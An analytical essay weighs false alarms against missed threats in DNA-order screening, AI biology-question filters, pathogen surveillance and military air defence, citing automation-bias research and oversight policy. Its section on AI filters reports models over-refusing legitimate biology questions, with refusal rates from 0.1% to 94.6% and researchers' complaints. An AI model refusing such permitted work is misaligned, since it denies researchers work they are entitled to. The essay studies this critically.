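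In the example of a million orders, wrongful rejections would rise from fewer than ten a year to between 100 and 1,100, even if the software got no worse. A supplier could be prosecuted for shipping a dangerous order but would lose only a sale by turning away a vaccine researcher.

Central standards also create the risk that one faulty update will disrupt many systems at once, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. If an update wrongly added a common laboratory gene, every approved screener could start flagging it, and DNA-printing machines across the country could stop making it. NIST could reduce this risk by testing each update on orders that suppliers have already cleared, then releasing it in stages.

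### Filters on biology questions

A vaccine designer and an attacker can ask an AI model the same question. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* notes that developing a live vaccine involves growing the germ it protects against. Anthropic told the publication that its Fable 5 model could beat experts at some biology tasks and give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift". The company therefore set tight limits, which it enforces with classifiers, small AI systems that help decide what the main model may answer. It later rewrote them to allow more biology questions.

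AI laboratories have set very different limits on which biology questions their models will answer. *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, May 2026) tested 19 leading models on the same 141 biology prompts. One model refused 0.1% of the time and another 94.6%. Some of the prompts had both peaceful and harmful uses, so a refusal may have been right, and these figures are not false alarm rates. Three models also failed to refuse a separate set of prompts that the researchers thought any model should decline.

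A single refusal rate cannot show whether a filter blocks the right prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test that counts wrongly refused prompts and wrongly answered prompts separately. It includes 144 harmless prompts that models should always answer, and others that they should refuse, some of which are suitable for verified researchers but not the general public. Across 52 models, refusal rates on the prompts that models should refuse differed by more than 90 percentage points.

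Biologists have complained that these filters obstruct their work. One researcher sought help from ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek while responding to the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease. The resulting post, *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, discusses the effects of safeguards against biological harm that also restrict work to prevent disease. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who described his daily experience with leading models as "one of frustration". LatchBio develops tools for biologists and has an interest in fewer refusals, but the RefusalBench results make such complaints credible.

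A filter will frustrate many more researchers than attackers because so few questions come from attackers. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day, ten of them from people planning harm. A filter that blocks 1% of harmless questions would block about 10,000 a day, or at least 1,000 for each dangerous one it stops. Reviewing those refusals at a minute each would take about 167 hours of work a day, and most users would give up before a reviewer reached them.

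Vetting the user once is more practical. If attackers are much rarer among verified researchers than among the general public, the same question is less likely to be dangerous when a verified researcher asks it. The laboratory can then relax the filter for that group only.

OpenAI offers "Trusted Access" to some researchers. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an academic's post on the company's forum, raises the concern that this will favour selected institutions. The post also says blanket refusals are a particular problem for scientists in Brazil and other countries. Customers of DNA suppliers face a similar bias when suppliers rely mainly on public records to establish who they are. A laboratory could let a researcher without such records supply a reference from a supervisor or an ethics committee.

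Vetting also has limits as a defence. Anthropic found suspicious requests through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with military ties, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Some people had hidden the purpose of their work, and a single request can look legitimate even when the whole project is dangerous. A respectable employer is therefore only partial evidence that a request is safe, and an AI laboratory may need to look for patterns across many requests.

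### Looking for germs that nobody has listed

BioWatch tests for a short list of germs. Sequencing all the genetic material in sewage or a patient's sample could reveal others, and AI software could pick out the unusual sequences from those of ordinary microbes. The Department of Homeland Security is running a prize contest for such algorithms. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues more generally that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as its dangers.

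Looking for anything unusual is a much looser test than looking for a listed germ. Sewage contains many harmless microbes that scientists have never catalogued, so the software has to learn which unfamiliar ones are dangerous. The department has already paused one attempt to do this with city air.

Suppose 100 treatment plants each send a sample every day, and the software wrongly flags one sample in 1,000. Officials would get about 37 false alarms a year. If a dangerous new outbreak occurred once every ten years and the system always caught it, each alarm would have about a 0.3% chance of being real. A second test that confirmed only one false alarm in 100 would raise that chance to about 21%.

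The second test would help this much only if its errors were independent of the first test's. If a harmless bacterium in the sewer set off the first alarm, sequencing another sample would probably detect it again. Testing sick people at nearby hospitals would provide better evidence, since a harmless bacterium would not be making them ill.

Officials would usually have days to check a warning of a biological threat, whereas the officers checking missile warnings in 1979 and 1980 had minutes. But an outbreak could grow while officials waited for confirmation. If infections doubled every three days, there would be about 60% more after two days and five times as many after a week. Health agencies could shorten the wait by arranging in advance which hospitals would test patients and who would pay.

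The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. Suppose closing a city needlessly would cost €1 billion, and failing to close it in a real outbreak would cost €20 billion. Under the threshold rule, closure makes sense once the chance of an outbreak exceeds about 5%. A first alarm that puts the chance at 0.3% is far too weak to justify closure, but it easily justifies testing a few dozen patients. Drastic measures are also hard to undo. Officials can lift a quarantine in a day, but that doesn't restore lost wages or reverse the side effects of a drug, and people may be slower to comply next time.

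### One missed attack against many delays

Defenders of strict screening argue that one engineered pandemic would do more harm than a great many delayed experiments. RAND Europe, whose figures support this argument, estimates that a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would do €12 trillion to €28 trillion of damage to the EU. It also estimates that compulsory screening would cost an average of €660 million a year and prevent €4.1 billion in expected losses, for a net benefit of about €3.5 billion. Its summary gives a net benefit of €4.6 billion, but the detailed results show that this figure is for 2036 alone.

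The estimate depends heavily on a forecast. Based on a survey of experts, RAND Europe assumes about a 1% chance that a biological event as harmful as COVID-19 will occur in 2027. Screening would stop being worthwhile if the true chance were below 0.06%, so it would still be worthwhile if the experts had overestimated the chance tenfold. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic donor, commissioned the study.

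This is a good argument for checking flagged orders, but a supplier must still decide what to do with each one. In the earlier example, there are 20,000 flags a year and one attacker every ten years. Suppose one attacker's order in 10,000 would lead to a €12 trillion pandemic, and refusing the order would prevent the attack 35% of the time, RAND Europe's estimate of the share of attacks that compulsory screening would stop. Missing an attacker's order then has an expected loss of €420 million. RAND Europe estimates that a refused order causes an average loss of €1,000 and that a review costs €100.

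By the threshold rule, a supplier with no further evidence should refuse an order if it has more than about a one in 420,000 chance of coming from an attacker. A flagged order in this example has a one in 200,000 chance, so the rule would have suppliers refuse every one. A review is better still, because it is cheap and supplies more evidence. The table assumes that reviewers wrongly refuse 3% of the flagged orders:

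| Policy for flagged orders | Reviews, per year | Harmless orders refused | Attackers missed | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship them all | €0 | €0 | €42 million | €42 million |
| Refuse them all | €0 | €20 million | €0 | €20 million |
| Review them, missing 10% of attackers | €2 million | €0.6 million | €4.2 million | €6.8 million |
| Review them, missing 50% of attackers | €2 million | €0.6 million | €21 million | €23.6 million |

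Review is the best policy as long as the reviewers pay attention. If they become so used to false alarms that they miss half the attackers, refusing everything would do slightly less harm.

The result also depends on the value of the blocked work. If flagged orders were worth €10,000 on average, refusing them all would lose €200 million a year, almost five times the loss from shipping them all. An average that high is quite possible, because people who order pieces of dangerous germs often work on vaccines or tests for them. Blocking their work could make the next pandemic worse, so the calculation should also include some catastrophic risk from refusing orders.

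The harm these defences cause is hard to measure. A shootdown has identifiable victims, but nobody can count the people who fell ill because a vaccine project started six months late. The documented harm consists mainly of refused requests and researchers' complaints. RAND Europe forecasts that compulsory screening would cost European research an average of €310 million a year, and the warnings about tired reviewers are also forecasts. Most of the benefit is a forecast too, since it consists of preventing attacks that might otherwise happen.

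Suppliers and AI laboratories could replace some of these forecasts with measurements by publishing how many people appeal a refusal, how many appeals succeed and how long each person waits. These figures would miss researchers who give up without appealing, so an AI laboratory could also have a sample of working biologists submit their ordinary questions, then count the refusals. NIST plans to test suppliers and screening programs by trying to get past them. It could use the same tests to check whether human reviewers still notice a dangerous order after clearing hundreds of harmless ones.

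## Which forms of human control reduced the harm

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. According to press reports, the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, which would mean a person decided to fire. On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after another US aircraft targeted it by mistake. People can misidentify friendly aircraft without any automated firing system, so putting a person in charge of an automated one won't prevent every such mistake. How many it prevents depends on what the person can check and how long the check takes.

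### Three F-15Es and an F-16

CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says the three F-15Es were "mistakenly shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses" during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. "Air defenses" could mean missile batteries or fighters. TWZ reported that the Wall Street Journal's sources said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that a single jet may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

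A fighter pilot can inspect a target up close, which a missile crew in a van cannot do. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force pilot said that a pilot usually sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and, if no friendly reply comes back, flies close enough to look. The former pilot found the suspected shootdown "perplexing" because allied pilots train to follow such procedures, and added that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. The F-15 crews survived, which suggested to the former pilot that small heat-seeking missiles had hit their aircraft from behind.

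If one pilot shot down all three jets, the losses probably came from a single mistake. A pilot who had decided that the group was hostile would have had no reason to identify each jet separately. The Kuwaitis also had reason to expect an attack, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

Three Iranian pilots offered another explanation in June, when they told state television that they had bombed an American camp in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5 jets and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reported their claim and noted that nobody had corroborated the account of a single F/A-18. If Iranian jets really were nearby, an aircraft in the area was more likely than usual to be hostile, and the Kuwaiti pilot's suspicion was more reasonable. But the men hid their faces and spoke on a channel run by one side in the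 war, which is reason to doubt their account.

The inquiry has not produced a public explanation. Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that it was still open in late September. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still relied on CENTCOM's statement from March. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the F-15Es' IFF sets were working or whether the Kuwaiti pilot looked before firing.

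Even less is public about the F-16. *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (CBS News, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, given two days after the loss, that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Iranian drones and missiles had been threatening merchant ships and American forces in the area. Rescuers recovered the pilot in good condition. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reported that a full investigation was under way and that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. The quoted assessment doesn't identify the other aircraft, so it doesn't show who or what misidentified the F-16.

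According to Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed* (2026), the Pentagon announced on the day of CENTCOM's statement that it would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" in its official terminology. Anyone counting such incidents in American records will have to search for both terms.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Experiments can separate the effect of a machine's advice from everything else that goes wrong in a battle. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task while watching a set of gauges. Some also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

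The researchers set the aid not to report six events. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these, while students without it responded to 97%. The aid also gave wrong instructions, and students followed about 65% of them even though the gauges showed otherwise. In a defensive system, the unreported events would be missed attacks, and the wrong instructions would be false alarms that a person acted on.

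Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it overlooked, compared with 3% for students working alone. Even if students caught every event the aid announced, it would reduce the total number they missed only if it overlooked fewer than about 7% of events (0.03/0.41). An air-defence crew on a long, quiet watch would catch far fewer than 97% of events unaided, so a much less reliable aid could still help them.

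In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, rather than trained operators, to identify military aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's. After answering, some participants received a suggestion from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

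This suggests that a short introduction to AI could do more harm than good, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured how much people already knew and did not teach them anything. People who know a lot about AI also differ in other ways, and the respondents were in no danger when they answered the survey.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with higher imagined stakes. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, identified one from memory and decided whether to fire on it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. They could not look at the images again, much like the Patriot crews who could not reach anyone with a wider view of the air traffic.

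Time and expertise don't remove automation bias, though expertise can reduce it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, about 80% of their grades were too. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers graded about 20% of scans correctly, moderately experienced readers 25% and very experienced readers 46%.

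In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73% on average. The rest saw advice without errors and averaged 85%. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, which included checking its output. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the doctors' tendency to follow wrong advice, but the course did not eliminate it.

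Doctors reading written cases have more time and usually better evidence than officers under attack, so the result is more relevant to a security analyst reviewing an AI agent's proposals than to a missile crew with 40 seconds. The crew is likely to accept a system's recommendations unchecked more often than the doctors did.

### What made people check

*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, found that pairs were as likely as individuals to overlook an event that the automated aid missed and to follow its wrong instructions. This suggests that adding people to watch the same screen, as in the larger Patriot control centre the Army tried out, may not help, because they can make the same mistake.

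The same study found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing events that the aid had missed. An instruction gives a person something specific to check, but to catch a missed event they have to keep watching everything, which the aid was supposed to do for them.

Letting trainees experience failures also makes them check automated aids more. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people managed a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later examined more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, though still not all of it. The study is small, but it supports the Army's decision to train Patriot crews on incidents like those of 2003.

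The evidence on accountability is mixed. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer errors of omission and commission if they were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An earlier study of airline pilots, *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), found that imposing accountability had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more. Professionals may already feel accountable, so imposing accountability adds little.

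Some pilots in that study also remembered warning signs that had not been there, because they expected the fault to produce them. Similarly, a crew member on USS Vincennes recalled the airliner at a height it reached only after the missile hit it. An inquiry that relies on memories will therefore tend to find more support for the operator's decision than existed at the time.

Designers can also change when people see a system's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of presenting an AI system's suggestions, using 199 participants. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide for themselves first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it than when they immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, but they liked these designs less. An analyst reviewing 23 containments a day could work this way, but a missile crew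 has no time to form an opinion before seeing the label.

Explanations alone are less effective than they seem. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. An explanation helps someone catch a mistake only if it contains something they can check against another source.

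### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The best-known comparison of how organisations supervise automated weapons comes from Georgetown University's Kahn and colleagues, who point out that Patriot and Aegis have very similar automatic functions. Both can label tracks by themselves, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire unless a person stops them. The Army and Navy chose to use these functions differently:

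| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | People identify tracks and decide whether to fire |
| People involved | A small crew in a van, plus a command post | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| What training stressed | Reacting quickly and trusting the system | The crew's responsibility, and the chance that equipment would fail |
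| Typical mistake in their examples | Crews accepted a wrong label in 2003 | The crew of USS Vincennes misread correct data in 1988 |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can create automation bias, and that relying more on human judgement also carries risks. They overstate the contrast by writing that Aegis identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft, when the system could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter.

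The comparison appeared in November 2024, a month before USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy Super Hornet. People aboard the Gettysburg decided to fire too, but their mistake looked more like the mistakes made with the Patriot, because the crew believed a display that was missing friendly IFF replies. The Navy's preference for human judgement gave the crew authority over the system, but they lacked the information they needed to doubt it.

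Kahn and colleagues cite a 1991 Navy training manual as evidence of healthy scepticism, but it has the same weakness. It warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises sending aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". That instruction cancels the warning when a crew most needs it. The manual was 33 years old by the time of the shootdown, so it isn't evidence of what Gettysburg's crew had learned, but they also took a missing reply to mean that the contact was an enemy.

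Having many people involved did not save the jet either. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that several people had information that could have corrected the mistake, and that word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread through the command channels while the ship could still fire. A large crew helps only if its members have practised together and know who can stop a launch.

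This evidence does not show which service's approach is safer. The Vincennes shootdown killed far more people than all of Patriot's mistakes in 2003, but everyone killed by the Vincennes was aboard one airliner. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly and civilian aircraft each system tracked, how often crews faced a real attack, and how many mistaken engagements they stopped in time. The two services have not published these figures for the same period.

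### When a veto exists only on paper

A person who may stop a machine still has to notice the mistake, have evidence that it is one, and act before the weapon fires. A rough formula is

share of wrong shots stopped = t × c × e

An operator can stop a wrong shot only if there is enough time to check it, the operator does check it, and the available evidence reveals the mistake. Suppose 50% of wrong shots leave enough time, the operator checks 40% of those, and the evidence reveals the mistake in 50% of the checks. The operator then stops 10% of the wrong shots. A battery that would make 100 mistakes with nobody watching would still make 90, even though the rules describe it as under human supervision.

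Training mostly makes crews more likely to check the information they have. It doesn't help a crew that can't radio anyone who knows what the aircraft is, as happened to the battery that shot down the Tornado. Even if that crew had checked everything available to them, they would have had little chance of discovering the mistake. The battery that killed Nathan White had a display that could have exposed the mistake, but its missiles launched as soon as someone brought the launchers to ready, which left almost no time to intervene.

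When a system requires human approval to fire, it holds fire if time runs out. Requiring approval doesn't raise c or e. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. They quote a researcher's description of such a system in the hands of poorly trained staff as "de facto a fully automated system". Nothing fires without approval, but if the person approves every target that appears, the system is in effect selecting the targets.

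An organisation can test whether a veto works by planting false targets in exercises, just as it can test security analysts with planted false verdicts. If operators veto 10% of the false targets and 5% of the real ones, the organisation can use the threshold rule to weigh the false targets they missed against the real ones they refused. It can't calculate either rate from a log showing that a person approved every action.

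### Who takes the blame

A nominal veto can also affect who gets blamed after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Elish argues that when a system fails, people blame the nearest human operator, even if that operator had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, Elish thinks an operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a situation they had rarely practised.

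Some of the air-defence cases fit this description. An Army board wanted to reprimand the Patriot tactical director for not aborting missiles that had launched as a result of his order to prepare. In Iran, the commander of the launcher that shot down Flight 752 received the longest prison sentence, while investigators excluded the decision to keep the airport open from their criticism of individuals. The inquiry into Gettysburg's shootdown harshly criticised the captain's decision, although the Navy has since spent heavily to correct deficiencies in Aegis.

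But operators sometimes had real control and misused it, so the machine is not always at fault. In Tehran, the operator fired twice without an order, which the procedure forbade. On Vincennes, the captain's chief adviser had the aircraft's correct altitude in front of him. As a rough test, if t or e in the formula above was near zero, the operator could not have prevented the accident by taking more care, and most of the responsibility belongs with whoever designed the arrangement.

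The experiments give limited support to the argument that the threat of punishment makes operators check, since accountability helped students but made no significant difference to pilots. Strict blame can also push operators towards whichever error they are less likely to be punished for. A crew punished for a friendly-fire incident may hesitate to fire at a real missile, just as a DNA supplier facing prosecution may turn away vaccine researchers.

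In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it makes flawed systems look acceptable. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they adopt the system. The officials who choose the arrangement would then have to justify it in advance, instead of leaving the operator to explain a failure afterwards, as usually happens now.

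### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy on these questions is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. Its demand for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" applies to commanders as well as operators, and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Its more specific requirements include:

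- realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, to check that a weapon behaves as expected and to reduce unintended engagements;
- controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear information about the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off;
- training and doctrine that teach commanders and operators what the system can and cannot do;
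- a review by senior officials before development of most autonomous weapons begins and another before they enter service.

Several of these requirements address failures in the cases described earlier. An indicator of IFF faults would have given Gettysburg's watch team a reason to doubt the display. A clear procedure for activating Patriot's launchers might have prevented an order to prepare them from resulting in a launch. But the Gettysburg shootdown happened almost two years after the revision, so the written requirement did not ensure that an older system met it.

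The directive exempts supervised defences from senior review when they protect against sudden or massed attack, which is when operators have the least time to use their veto. One reason for the exemption is that a slow approval process could leave soldiers without protection from missiles. It covers only the senior review, so the duties to test the system and train its operators still apply.

The directive is an internal policy, so it has less force than a law. The Secretary of Defense can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The White House has ordered a review that could change the directive, but the 2023 requirements apply to the US military until a new version replaces them. They don't bind an ally such as Kuwait, whose forces share the same airspace.

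### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares eight ways of controlling an automated defence. "Rule change only" means that an organisation adopted the arrangement but there is no good evidence that harm fell as a result.

| Arrangement and case | Failure it addresses | Time it needs | Evidence that harm fell | Cost in missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before firing: Patriot's Weapon Safe control and manual mode against aircraft, after 2003 | The computer fires on a wrong label | Seconds to minutes for each target | Rule change only; friendly-fire errors continued in later tests | Crews may be too slow for a massed attack |
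| Veto: Patriot's automatic mode, 2003 | The computer is about to fire by mistake | Less than the time before launch | None; crews failed to stop fatal shots | Low, since the system fires if nobody acts |
| Second sensor: American missile warnings, 1979 and 1980 | A fault in one sensor or display | Under a minute if both are already in view | Good; officers recognised false attacks within minutes | An attack that only one sensor detects may look false |
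| Higher authority: Air Force approval for each Patriot shot, April 2003 | A crew with a poor view of the air traffic | A radio call and a decision | Rule change only; no more missiles arrived to test it | Potentially severe against ballistic missiles |
| Expert conference: BioWatch | A harmless germ matches a dangerous one | Hours | Fairly good; 149 positives led to no needless mass treatment | People exposed in a real attack would wait longer for medicine |
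| Staged release: Cloudflare, after 2025 | One faulty change reaches every machine | Minutes to hours | Partial; a slow deletion in February 2026 took about a quarter of the address blocks offline before staff stopped it | Most machines wait for new protection |
| Threshold change: NHS COVID-19 app, 2020 and 2021 | Too many or too few alerts | Weeks to measure the effect, none for each alert | Good for the 2020 change, which aimed to prevent more infections; weaker for the 2021 cut | A stricter setting misses more infections |
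| Reversal: Cloudflare, December 2025 | A harmful action that someone can undo | 24 minutes to withdraw the change, about one more to recover | Good; CrowdStrike's customers, who often had to repair computers by hand, took hours or days | Undoing a correct action lets the attacker back in |

The forms of human control with the best evidence of reducing harm mostly gave people new information or let them undo mistakes. An officer who compared NORAD's display with the raw sensor data had evidence unaffected by the fault. BioWatch's committees could ask whether anyone was ill. By contrast, an operator approving a Patriot shot may see only the computer's label for the target and the data behind it, and has to decide before more data arrives.

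Part of the difference comes from the settings in which people tried each arrangement. Officials in conferences had minutes or hours to decide, while people approving or vetoing an action had seconds. Evidence is also easier to collect for frequent decisions, such as the NHS app's alerts, than for rare events such as shootdowns.

It is much less certain how many attacks these controls would let through than how much harm they prevent. No attack came while the Air Force's restriction on Patriot was in place, and BioWatch's committees never faced a real germ release. A control can therefore have an excellent record only because nobody needed the protection it delays. Exercises with planted attacks would provide some of the missing evidence, if planners measured delays and refusals as carefully as mistaken shots.

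Requiring two independent sensors to agree before acting greatly reduces false alarms but misses more real attacks. Suppose each sensor detects 95% of real attacks and wrongly reports one harmless object in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated. Acting only when both agree cuts false alarms to one harmless object in a million, but raises missed attacks from 5% to almost 10%. That is well worth doing when the target may be an airliner, but not when a missed missile would hit a barracks. A battery could require agreement before firing at anything that might be an aircraft, and act on one sensor when a track is far too fast to be one. This rule would still depend on a correct speed reading. The reading was wrong when interference created false ballistic missiles over Iraq, so the second sensor would have to measure speed independently.
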